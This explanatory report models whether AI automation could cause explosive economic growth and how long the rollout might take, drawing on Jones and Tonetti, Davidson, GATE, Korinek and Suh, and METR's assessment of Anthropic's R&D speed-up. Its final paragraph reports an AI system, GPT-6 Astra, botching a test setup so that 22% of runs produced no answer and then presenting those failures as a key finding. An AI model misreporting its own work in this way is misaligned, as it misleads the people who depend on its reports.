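| Year | Growth (March) | Income relative to 2% trend (March) | Growth (May) | Income relative to 2% trend (May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2% | – | 4.7% | – |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 1.4 times | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 9.6% | 2.4 times | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | – | 7.4 times | – | 23.5 times |

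Extrapolating from these figures, growth would pass 30% in about 2051 in the March version and about 2047 in the May version.

These dates assume that the break happened in 2020. US income per person has not grown by 4% a year since then, so if such a break is still to come, the dates are too early. A break in 2027 would delay the start of explosive growth by seven years, to between 2054 and 2058.

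Growth accelerates because the automation rate rises over time, which it does not do on a fixed-share path. To reach 9.6% growth in 2040, the automation rate must rise from 4% at the start to as much as 7%. This is still well below the 18% needed for 30% growth at this value of σ.

### Why the acceleration takes decades

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number they call Φ. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually grows for each 1% growth in total output, and so in research spending:

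Φ = λ/(1−φ) × [θℓ + θk × s/(1−s)]

The first part, λ/(1−φ), is the percentage by which the stock of ideas grows for each 1% growth in research. It is one third in both simulations. A 1% increase in ideas improves people by θℓ% and machines by θk%. The capital share, s, settles at about 36%. With θℓ at 0.5 and θk at 4.13, Φ is 0.95. In the computer scenario, θk is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

When Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is 0.95 and the population grows 1% a year, growth settles at 19% a year. That is very fast but below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and the economy takes a very long time to approach it. If the population stopped growing, income growth would eventually fall to zero.

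When Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. If g is the initial growth rate, the approximate time until output becomes infinite is:

Time to explosion = 1 / ((Φ−1) × g)

For the computer scenario, with initial growth of 4.2%, Jones and Tonetti calculate that income would become infinite in 23 years. At this value of Φ, the growth rate roughly doubles every time income doubles, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The first takes about 12 years, the second about six and the third about three, and infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time.

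The formula is only a rough guide, as Jones and Tonetti say, and their full simulation takes nearly 40 years. Simulated income rises about 3.6-fold between 2020 and 2040. With Φ at 2.06, the formula implies that growth should become nearly four times as fast, but it becomes only 2.3 times as fast in the simulation. The loop takes time to reach full strength because capital and ideas both have to accumulate.

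Even so, the formula shows how much the starting speed matters:

| Φ | Initial growth of 2% | Initial growth of 4.2% | Initial growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 250 years | 119 years | 50 years |
| 1.5 | 100 years | 48 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 50 years | 24 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 25 years | 12 years | 5 years |

Growth passes 30% before each period ends, by about four years when Φ is 2 and 19 years when Φ is 1.2.

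Raising Φ above 1 therefore changes little in this century if growth starts at 2%. In the slow simulation, Φ is already close to 1. If the capital share stayed at its 2023 level of 42% instead of settling at 36%, Φ would be about 1.16 and growth would eventually explode, but only after roughly 300 years. In the January draft of the paper, which used a σ of 0.5, Φ was above 1. Yet Jones and Tonetti reported that output would be only 4% above trend after 20 years and 19% after 40, fairly close to the later results.

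Φ also depends on the measured automation rate. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / output growth

With people improving by 0.5% a year and output growing by 3%, Φ reaches 1 at an automation rate of 1.75%, barely above the measured 1.7%. If the true rate were half the measured one, Φ would be 0.57, and growth would eventually settle at 1.3% a year. The data can't show whether Φ is above or below 1 for the US economy, but they suggest that any acceleration from past patterns alone would be slow.

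### When AI does the research on AI

The feedback loop in Jones and Tonetti's model moves at the pace of the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues, whose 2026 simulation produces explosive growth within six years, study a loop that runs through AI research. In their model, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments.

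In one model, economic growth explodes if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Technological feedback is the extra research that better technology makes possible, and economic feedback is the extra research that higher output pays for. Automation strengthens both, because investors can add more machines but not more human researchers. As calibrated, the model crosses the threshold for explosive growth when about 13% of tasks across all sectors are automated.

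An earlier research note, which draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, helps to explain this surprisingly low figure. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses r for the number of times a technology doubles when the total work that has gone into it doubles. If better technology then does more of that work, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. The note illustrates this with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

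They consider three loops and estimate the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Loop | What AI does | r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes better AI software | About 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | At least 1 | 80% |

These chances assume that AI has fully automated the work in the loop and that people do nothing to slow it down. Chip technology gets a lower chance than its high r suggests, partly because some experts think current chips are approaching fundamental limits. Chip production has an r of at least 1 because doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, as long as raw materials don't become much harder to extract.

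When several loops run together, their values of r add up, here to about 6.2. If AI did the same share of the work in every loop and there were no bottlenecks, the combined strength would be 6.2 times that share. It would exceed 1 once AI did 16% of the work, close to the 13% in the full model. In this rough version, the threshold is low mainly because past research has improved chips so quickly. Without the chip technology loop, AI would have to do about 45% of the work to reach it.

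Bottlenecks make it much harder to stay above the threshold, because AI then contributes less at the margin as it becomes more abundant. If AI labour rises tenfold with no further automation, AI's marginal contribution falls from 13% to about 1.5% at σ = 1/2, and to below 0.1% at σ = 0.3. This helps to explain how American businesses could automate so many tasks after 1950 without causing explosive growth.

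### Why one model takes six years and the other forty

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, automation jumps to 100% of software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and there are no bottlenecks. The simulation therefore shows what could happen after such a jump, but not how long it would take to automate that much work.

The result is possible because the values of r add up to 1.45. Automating all of software contributes 1.2, and automating 5% of the other two loops contributes 0.25. The time-to-explosion formula also works for this kind of loop, with g as the growth rate of the total research done so far. Computing power for virtual researchers has recently doubled every ten months, a continuous growth rate of 83% a year. A loop with an r of 1.45 explodes in less than three years if g starts at that rate, and in 111 years if g starts at 2%.

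Starting speed is thus probably the largest reason the two papers differ. AI technology is already improving very fast, so a loop that depends mainly on AI needs only slightly increasing returns to explode within a few years. Jones and Tonetti's loop has stronger increasing returns in the computer scenario, but it starts from economy-wide growth of about 4%.

The results also depend heavily on whether automation is gradual or already complete. At the 4% rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, machines need about 17 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do, and human tasks limit growth throughout their simulations. Davidson and colleagues skip this period for software research by treating it as fully automated, so no human tasks are left to limit it.

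The six-year result is sensitive to the returns to software research. If r for software were 0.7, well within the estimated range, the total strength would be 0.95, and progress would not keep accelerating. Even if technology did explode, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect returns to diminish more steeply near physical limits until r falls below 1, so the acceleration would be only one part of an S-shaped curve.

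Neither model directly estimates when AI will be able to do all software research. Davidson and colleagues' simulation is the better guide to what follows in software research if AI gains that ability suddenly, while Jones and Tonetti's model is better for an economy in which machines still take over tasks gradually.

### Bottlenecks within research

Automating research could also have a smaller effect than in the six-year simulation. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones suggested in a 2025 paper that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research itself. But in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he argued that faster research could become AI's most important economic effect, because innovation drives the long-run rise in living standards.

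The formula for a one-time gain when nobody changes jobs shows roughly how tight these limits could be. Jones and Tonetti use a version that weights tasks by their share of costs. If AI does unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up half of research costs, and the amount of other work stays the same, total research doubles if σ is 1/2 and rises by 35% if σ is 0.3. The usual estimate is that 1% more research effort raises productivity by 0.32%, so even doubling research would eventually raise productivity by only about 25%.

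The remaining research tasks could include testing a drug on patients, building a prototype or waiting for a crop to grow. Better AI might eventually take over some of these. Others take time no matter who does them, so automating them doesn't necessarily remove the bottleneck.

Software research has fewer physical steps than most fields, so it is a more plausible candidate for full automation, but it still needs computing power for experiments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a review that takes this into account and puts r for software between 0.5 and 2. Values in that range can produce either an explosion or a slowdown, which is consistent with their estimate of a 50% chance.

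More and better chips would ease the shortage of computing power, but the loop's speed would then depend partly on factories and their machines. If chip production is hard to automate, then for a long time software research could move fast while automation spreads slowly.

### Whether AI is just another machine

The slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulations depends on treating AI as a continuation of earlier automation, or at most as a faster version of it. Dominic Coey objects to this in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, written in March 2026 in response to the January draft. He thinks the model is reasonable for measuring past automation, but that nothing in it is specific to AI, even though AI has advanced rapidly in the past few years.

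One of his objections is that the model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than the rest of technology improves. Separate research sectors, as in Davidson and colleagues' model, are one way to fix this. A separate feedback loop for AI would improve AI sooner, but total output would rise quickly only if better AI took over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if unlimited free software replaced only what software does now, it would raise US output by about 2% at σ = 1/2 and by less at σ = 0.3. Software that could operate robots or run a laboratory would have a far larger effect.

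Coey also doubts that the difficulty of finding ideas will stay the same. AI might help scientists to combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and to choose better experiments, which would raise λ. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, φ is −2, meaning that past discoveries make new ones much harder to find. If AI raised φ to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then explode, but by the formula this would still take about 118 years from a starting rate of 2%. Raising φ to 0, so that past discoveries no longer made new ones harder to find, would cut that to about 27 years.

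He also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers grow through investment. This would address the main drag on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labour. However, the model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they can do more cheaply. A digital worker that writes code for less than a programmer costs is, in the model's terms, a machine that has automated coding. The proposal changes the results only if digital workers can take over the remaining tasks sooner than other machines would, so it is a claim about the automation rate.

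Coey's more distinctive objection concerns tasks that people and machines do together. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines do each task, and that people improve at theirs by only 0.5% a year. If a nurse or an electrician with an AI assistant keeps getting more productive, their work becomes less of a bottleneck even if no one automates it. If the same stock of ideas made people improve by 2% a year, the approximation for Φ would rise from about 1 to about 1.5. But the historical accounts show little improvement of this kind, despite decades of better tools. A task that always needs a person could also limit growth permanently.

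Coey acknowledges that it is far easier to suggest such extensions, including research aimed at the bottlenecks, than to model them. Several would plausibly make growth speed up sooner, but without a model nobody knows how many years sooner.

General-purpose robots would be a more radical change than most of these extensions. σ has such a strong effect in the simulations because the scarce tasks are the ones people do, and people's productivity grows slowly. If robots could do nearly all physical work, the scarce inputs would instead be things like energy and materials, which investment can expand. The disagreement would then be mostly about when robots will be able to do that work. To take over 95% of today's human tasks within ten years, machines would have to take over about 26% of the remaining tasks each year, more than six times the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario.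 Rapid progress on well-defined computer tasks makes it more plausible that automation will go much faster than in the past, but it isn't direct evidence that robots can take over tasks at that rate.

Growth might still explode even if the last tasks are automated slowly. In *Data-Driven Automation*, automation always slows down in the long run, and the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, which is slower than on a fixed-share path. If the share shrank in proportion to 1/t, people would do 10% of tasks in year 10, 1% in year 100 and 0.1% only in year 1,000. Growth still explodes once capital can accumulate, while wages stagnate in the long run. This is because machines keep improving at the tasks they already do and people invest in more machines, which together can matter more than how fast the last human tasks are automated. But this is a long-run result, and it doesn't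 establish that the explosion would come within decades.

### Evidence from AI research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an eleven-week investigation inside the company, in which METR reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees.

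METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the speedup, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to help from AI. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

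The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR measured it with an index that combines many benchmarks, comparing progress since October 2025 with the preceding year and a half. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

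The assessment supports the first step of the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, but doesn't establish that the loop can sustain an explosion. If AI suddenly doubled the amount of research, progress would initially be faster even with an r of 0.5, but would then slow down as ideas became harder to find. With an r above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if AI's share of the work stopped rising. If the pace of progress doubled once over about a year, that would be consistent with either value of r. However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

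Faster progress on benchmarks is also hard to translate into an automation rate for the whole economy. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and many of the tasks people still do in hospitals or on building sites don't have them. It would be generous to assume that doubling the pace of AI progress would double the automation rate from 1.7% to 3.4%. Even then, the rate would be close to the 4% at which Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario begins, and the economy would still be decades away from 30% growth.

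Faster AI research shortens only the part of a rollout spent waiting for better AI. If a 30-year rollout consisted of 20 years of waiting for capable enough AI and ten years of companies adopting it, doubling the pace of AI progress would halve the wait and shorten the rollout to 20 years. For a hundredfold gain in output, average growth would rise from 17% to 26% a year. If the wait were originally ten years and adoption took 20, the rollout would still take 25 years, and growth would average 20%.

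## How much harder the last tasks are to automate

How long it takes to develop capable enough AI depends on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first. Several models measure a task's difficulty by the computing power needed to train an AI system that can do it. In these models, tasks become automatable in order of difficulty, and the rollout lasts as long as developers take to increase their computing power from the level needed for the easy tasks to the level needed for the hardest. Figures without a cited source are original calculations.

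### From computing power to years

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less computation. These models therefore count effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers express gaps in effective compute as orders of magnitude, each of which is a tenfold increase. The time to cross a gap is:

Years = orders of magnitude in the gap / orders of magnitude gained per year

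Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated that AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute to train as AI that can do a fifth of them by economic value. Davidson thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. Human investment alone would increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four would take about eight years.

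Recent growth has been about twice as fast. Korinek and Suh report that the computation used in leading AI systems doubles about every six months, which is a fourfold increase, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, a year. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that computer vision algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, which adds another 0.4 orders a year. At the combined rate of one order a year, a gap of four orders would take four years to close, and a gap of ten orders would take ten.

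Training runs can't grow this fast for long, because they would become too expensive. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, quadrupling the computation each year requires roughly tripling the spending each year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $65 trillion in ten years. World output is roughly $100 trillion in Davidson's figures. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the growth can continue until 2030, unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, or chips or energy run short.

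The next table shows how much the result depends on which trends continue. The figure for the world's chips is the ten-month doubling time that Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia chips in use.

| What keeps growing | Orders per year | Time to cross 4 orders | Time to cross 10 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the computation that a dollar buys | 0.12 | 33 years | 83 years |
| The same, plus algorithms that double in efficiency every 16 months | 0.35 | 12 years | 29 years |
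| The same, but with algorithms doubling every 9 months | 0.52 | 8 years | 19 years |
| The world's AI chips, plus algorithms doubling every 9 months | 0.76 | 5 years | 13 years |
| Leading training runs, plus algorithms doubling every 9 months | 1.0 | 4 years | 10 years |

### Where the limit of 30 to 40 years comes from

Erdil and Besiroglu answer the slow-rollout objection by arguing that the largest plausible gap suggested in any detailed study of AI progress is about ten orders of magnitude. Because better hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets all help to close it, they find an 80-year delay implausible and regard 30 to 40 years as the slowest likely rollout.

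They don't show how they get from ten orders of magnitude to 30 or 40 years. The table suggests that crossing ten orders takes 29 years if training budgets never grow and algorithms improve at the slower of the two rates they cite. It would take 40 years if progress slowed further, to a quarter of an order a year. The 80-year rollout in the objection is roughly what happens if budgets stay flat and algorithms stop improving altogether. So 30 to 40 years is a fairly generous upper limit on how long computing power could delay automation.

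The limit is weaker for the whole rollout. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two sources for the size of the gap, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra and Davidson's 2023 report. Davidson's estimate covers only cognitive tasks. These include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe, but not the manual work. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the limit to the whole economy, even though they name general-purpose robotics as the most likely cause of a long delay.

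The objection is also about data, which extra chips don't necessarily provide. Suppose the hardest physical tasks need 10,000 times as much robot data as the easiest. Collecting that much would take about 13 years if the stock of useful data doubled every year, but about 40 years if it doubled every three years. The computing estimates don't rule out the slower pace.

Even a 40-year rollout could end in explosive growth, since it is well within the 64-year limit for automation at an even pace with a hundredfold gain and σ at 1/2. But the last tasks can't be spread over too wide a range of effective compute. Machines have to take over about 1.6% of all tasks in the final year, so if effective compute grows by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the last order of magnitude has to unlock at least 6% of tasks. If tasks are spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude, each one unlocks 10%,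 which is enough.

### How Davidson's estimate became three years

Davidson's eight-year figure leaves out the help that AI gives to its own development. A more careful model of human investment, with additional bottlenecks, lengthened the rollout to about 12 years. Adding AI's contribution to research and to economic growth shortened it to about five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median fell to about three years:

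| Percentile of simulations | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 |
| 90th | 12.5 |
| 99th | 28 |

These results include only simulations in which AI can do every cognitive task by 2100. A rollout of 30 to 40 years is longer than the rollout in at least 99% of them. After allowing for what the model omits, such as delays in training and deploying AI, Davidson still gave a 10% chance to a rollout of more than 20 years.

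The median is so low partly because the total difficulty of full automation limits the gap. If AI that can do everything needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the gap can't be four orders of magnitude. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the research, Davidson found it hard to get a rollout longer than ten years without assuming that full automation would take at least 10^38 operations with 2020 algorithms.

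The summary also explains that the gap might be wide because AI has large advantages over people at only some kinds of work. It does well when it can practise on huge amounts of data, when checking an answer is easier than finding one, and when mistakes do little harm. A fifth of the economy's tasks might have these features, while the rest need far more capable systems. Davidson saw a small version of this in language models, which seemed likely to need about four orders of magnitude less training for some tests than for others. Tasks across the economy probably vary more than these tests do.

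Comparisons with biology suggest a narrower gap. Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, although human brains are only about three times as large. Davidson noted that such comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, which leaves out the possibility that AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others. They are therefore weak evidence about the last tasks, which are probably those where AI has no special advantage.

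### How the estimates compare with progress since

Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. In the documentation for its growth model, Epoch AI takes a central figure of 10^36.5 operations from Cotra's report, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41. Davidson's best guess was similar, at 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, training AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks would take 10^32 operations.

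Epoch AI puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at about 5 × 10^25 operations. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months from 2020, they were about a hundred times as efficient by then, and this run was equivalent to about 5 × 10^27 operations with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute has since grown tenfold each year and continues to do so, it will reach Davidson's lower threshold in 2029 and the upper one in 2033. The median simulation in the 2023 report reached full cognitive automation in 2043, about ten years later than the recent pace would imply.

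The thresholds may also be too high. METR's 2026 assessment tentatively attributes most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to help from AI, when leading systems were, by the same arithmetic, still more than two orders of magnitude short of 10^32. This does not clearly contradict Davidson, who expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. But if the total requirement is lower than Davidson assumed, the gap is probably smaller too. Davidson's rollouts became significantly faster when the requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^31.

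Developers can also cross the gap with reasoning models, which spend more computation on each problem when they run and so can do tasks that would otherwise require a larger training run. Davidson expected something like this to bring full automation forward by about five years. Reasoning models also make the old estimates of training requirements a less reliable guide to when AI will be able to do the hard tasks.

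### When some tasks are much harder than the rest

Tasks may not be evenly spread between the easiest and the hardest. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* uses Davidson's model to simulate two less favourable cases. In one, AI never gets beyond a certain share of tasks:

| Share of tasks that AI can ever do | First year with growth of at least 10% | Last such year | Peak growth |
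|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 | No end | 85% |
| 95% | 2037 | 2084 | 71% |
| 80% | 2038 | 2052 | 44% |
| 60% | 2038 | 2048 | 23% |
| 40% | 2044 | 2049 | 12% |
| 20% | Never | – | 6% |

By interpolation between these results, growth becomes explosive if AI can do about two-thirds of tasks. That threshold is much lower than the 97% required in the earlier toy model when automation was spread evenly over 50 years, because automation is far faster in the simulation and investment and research add to growth. Fast growth also continues for years after automation stops, because the number of machines doing the automated tasks keeps growing.

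In the other case, AI can eventually do everything, but some tasks form a long tail that needs up to nine more orders of magnitude of training. The simulation without a tail peaks at 109% here, so these results are not directly comparable with those for ceilings:

| Share of tasks in the tail | Extra orders of magnitude | Peak growth | Years from 10% growth to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 109% | 5 |
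| 10% | 9 | 60% | 15 |
| 30% | 9 | 35% | 24 |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 9 |
| 50% | 6 | 45% | 16 |
| 50% | 9 | 37% | 41 |

Growth becomes explosive even in the hardest case, where half of all tasks are in the tail and the tail spans nine extra orders of magnitude. In that case, however, full automation comes 41 years after growth first reaches 10%.

The toy model helps explain how a rollout this long can still include an early burst. Suppose machines take over the easy half of tasks at an even pace over five years. With a hundredfold total gain and σ at 1/2, output grows by 35% in the fifth year, close to the simulated peak. The size of this burst depends on how quickly machines take over the easy half, and the time they need for the other half doesn't affect it. If the easy half takes ten years, growth reaches only 17%. For growth to reach 30%, the easy half can take no longer than a little under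 six years.

Growth after the burst depends on how many tasks are in the tail. If machines take over the remaining half at an even pace over the next 36 years, growth in the toy model drops to about 5% and then climbs to 27% in the final year. In the simulation, growth stays above 10% throughout because investment and research continue. If the tail contains only a tenth of tasks, each of its nine orders of magnitude accounts for little more than 1% of all tasks, too few for a second burst at the end. This fits the paper's finding that growth sometimes peaks before full automation, particularly when the tasks in the tail are few but hard to automate.

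A tail that contains more tasks also takes longer to automate, even when its hardest tasks are no harder. Compared with the simulation without a tail, a tail spanning nine extra orders of magnitude adds ten years if it contains a tenth of tasks and 36 years if it contains half. This is probably because AI does less of the research and output grows more slowly, so computing power grows more slowly too. A long tail of physical tasks could therefore slow the progress needed to automate them.

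These simulations assume that firms adopt AI for a task as soon as it can do it. They also start from Davidson's fast model. If automating the easy half of tasks took 20 years instead of five, for whatever reason, neither the simulations nor the toy model would give grounds to expect an early burst of growth.

### If the tail never ends

Korinek and Suh consider an extreme long tail, in which task difficulty has no upper limit. Their argument for a limit is that people do every task with a brain of finite computing capacity. Their argument against one is partly social, since people may refuse to let machines act as priests, judges or lawmakers, however capable they become.

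They simulate full automation after five years and after 20, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for when AI could match people at all cognitive tasks. In both cases tasks are evenly spread up to the hardest one. A 20-year rollout then means that the last task to be automated needs 12 orders of magnitude more computation than the first if computation doubles every six months, but only three orders of magnitude more if it doubles every two years.

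Growth settles at 18% a year in both cases, while automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing, gives growth of only about 2%. Under this slower automation, wages rise along with output and are about 50% higher after 20 years. With full automation, whether it takes five years or 20, wages end up about 64% below their starting level, because a worker can then earn only as much as a unit of machinery that does the same work.

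Korinek and Suh prove that this collapse follows full automation however much people save. It is less certain that the collapse is permanent, because that depends on the productivity of machines and workers never improving. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise again from their lower level. Korinek and Suh also find that deliberately slowing automation could benefit workers significantly, though it would mean giving up a growing share of output.

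In this model, slow progress and a thick tail have the same effect. Wages and output depend on the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, which is the growth rate of computing power multiplied by a measure of how thin the tail is. This is why one version of Korinek and Suh's abstract says wages may rise forever if the tail is thick enough, while another says they may do so if automation is slow enough. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI (2024)*, which summarises the scenarios, adds that automation can reduce wages if it is too fast, even if it is never complete.

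However, a tail thick enough for the 1% path is hard to explain by computing requirements alone. At 1% a year, automating 90% of the remaining tasks would take 230 years. Even if computation doubled every two years, it would grow by 35 orders of magnitude in that time. Epoch AI estimates that waste heat limits the world to about 2 × 10^38 operations a year, only ten orders of magnitude above the roughly 10^28 available to run AI at the start of 2025. Better algorithms could get more out of the same computation, but probably not another 25 orders of magnitude. If the remaining tasks did require that much computation, automation would eventually stop, and the economy would look more like the simulations with a ceiling. Steady automation at 1% a year is easier to explain by laws, preferences or the cost of robots.

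An endless tail doesn't necessarily rule out explosive growth either. In an extension where machines also do research, Korinek and Suh find that output explodes once automation passes a certain level. If machines do a share β of production tasks and γ of research tasks, the condition is:

γ > (1−β) × (1−φ)

With φ at −2, as in Jones and Tonetti's calibration, growth explodes once machines do more than three-quarters of both kinds of task. The result's main weakness is that it assumes σ is 1, so abundant machine work can always make up for scarce human work. With σ below 1, the tasks left to humans would hold growth back more and more as machines multiplied.

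### What GATE assumes

Epoch AI's *GATE* includes the gap in computing power in a full model of the economy. By default, automation starts to rise when a training run reaches 10^30.5 operations and is complete at 10^36.5. Each of the six orders of magnitude in between makes it possible to automate another sixth of the tasks that people do at the start. Epoch AI describes the evidence for this gap as weak and considers a range of about four to nine orders. At half an order a year, a rate based on current trends, crossing six orders would take 12 years.

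Harder tasks also take more computation to run once the software has been trained. The easiest task in GATE is reading printed characters, and doing one worker's share of it takes 10^15 operations a year. The hardest takes 10^24, about 30 times Epoch AI's figure for the human brain. Even with the necessary software, the computing power available at the start of 2025 could have replaced only about 10,000 workers at the hardest task. This could also delay automation of the last tasks, though if the number of replaceable workers grew tenfold a year, it would reach ten billion within six years.

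Extra computation at run time can also substitute for training. In GATE, a system that uses up to 100,000 times as much computation to run can do tasks that would otherwise require about 300 times as much training computation. At the upper limit, the computing power available in early 2025 couldn't have replaced a single worker at the hardest task. Reasoning models may therefore be able to do a task several years before they can do it with little enough computation to affect growth.

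In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI reports growth of roughly 6% to 60% a year during automation, or two to 20 times the usual 3%, with most of the gains arriving over about a decade. Even under conservative assumptions about research, the world in the model has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within 20 years. These results assume that enough computation can eventually automate any task, and that software can replace people without robots. But GATE also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would add to growth.

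GATE's most aggressive results come largely from its assumption about investment. At the start of 2025, the largest training run was 4.8 orders of magnitude below the point where automation begins to rise. Run-time computation immediately makes up 2.5 of those orders. GATE also assumes a single planner who knows that full automation is coming and immediately spends nearly $20 trillion a year on AI, about 100 times the roughly $200 billion that Epoch AI estimates was spent on computing in 2024. That increase could contribute as many as two more orders, although GATE includes steep costs for expanding chip production quickly. Together, run-time computation and the extra spending nearly close the gap, which helps to explain how the default simulation reaches 23% growth in 2027.

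Real investors don't know how far automation will go. Potlogea and Ho ran a version in which investors think there is an even chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks. This uncertainty, combined with the assumption that developers capture only part of the value they create, cut first-year AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above any real figure. If investors became convinced that the remaining tasks couldn't be automated, spending would presumably fall much further, and a gap that should take 12 years to cross could take several decades.

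## How quickly businesses and governments let automation spread

The ability to automate a task doesn't raise output until machines are actually doing the task. AI may be able to draft contracts or drive lorries for years before law firms and hauliers let it. The rollout time, T, therefore depends both on how quickly AI gains abilities and on how long people take to start using them. As before, figures without a cited source are original calculations.

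### Delaying a rollout and stretching it

Suppose AI becomes able to do the first tasks in 2030 and the last in 2050, with the rest spread evenly in between. If every task then takes 15 years to come into use, the rollout runs from 2045 to 2065. It still lasts 20 years, so growth peaks at the same rate, but later. Peak growth is lower if the tasks AI learns last also take longest to come into use, because the rollout then lasts longer. If the early tasks take longest, perhaps because firms struggle with their first AI system but add others easily, the rollout is shorter and growth peaks higher.

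The next table uses the toy model of an even-pace path, with a hundredfold total gain and σ at 1/2:

| Wait for the first tasks | Wait for the last tasks | Rollout | Peak growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2030–2050 | 110% |
| 15 years | 15 years | 2045–2065 | 110% |
| 15 years | 5 years | 2045–2055 | 261% |
| None | 30 years | 2030–2080 | 39% |
| None | 50 years | 2030–2100 | 27% |

In this model, growth stays below 30% throughout only if delays add more than 44 years to a 20-year rollout. A delay at the start also gives companies time to build the machines that a fast rollout needs.

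Slow spread from firm to firm holds back growth more. If each task takes 13 years or more to spread evenly across the economy, growth in the same 20-year rollout never reaches 30%, even though the whole process takes only 33 years. The last tasks come into use gradually, so the final bottlenecks never disappear all at once. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it counts a task that half of firms have automated as half a task, while in practice customers can move to the firms that automate first.

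### Reorganising firms

Firms took decades to adapt to electricity. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), dates Edison's early experiments with electric lighting to the 1870s and says that electrification had transformed factories and city life fifty years later. Computers spread perhaps twice as fast. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers' share of US business income peaked around the late 1990s, about 25 years after the early computers that Jones compares with today's. Both periods include years when engineers were still improving the technology, so they overstate how long reorganisation alone took.

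In *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies did. Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that earlier machines automated small segments of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, while AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once and fit into existing processes. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, replies that firms have always had strong reasons to automate their most expensive work, yet growth stayed steady.

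Besiroglu's argument depends on AI being good enough to replace a worker outright, which it usually isn't yet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded leading models on tasks Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards an employee would have to meet. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

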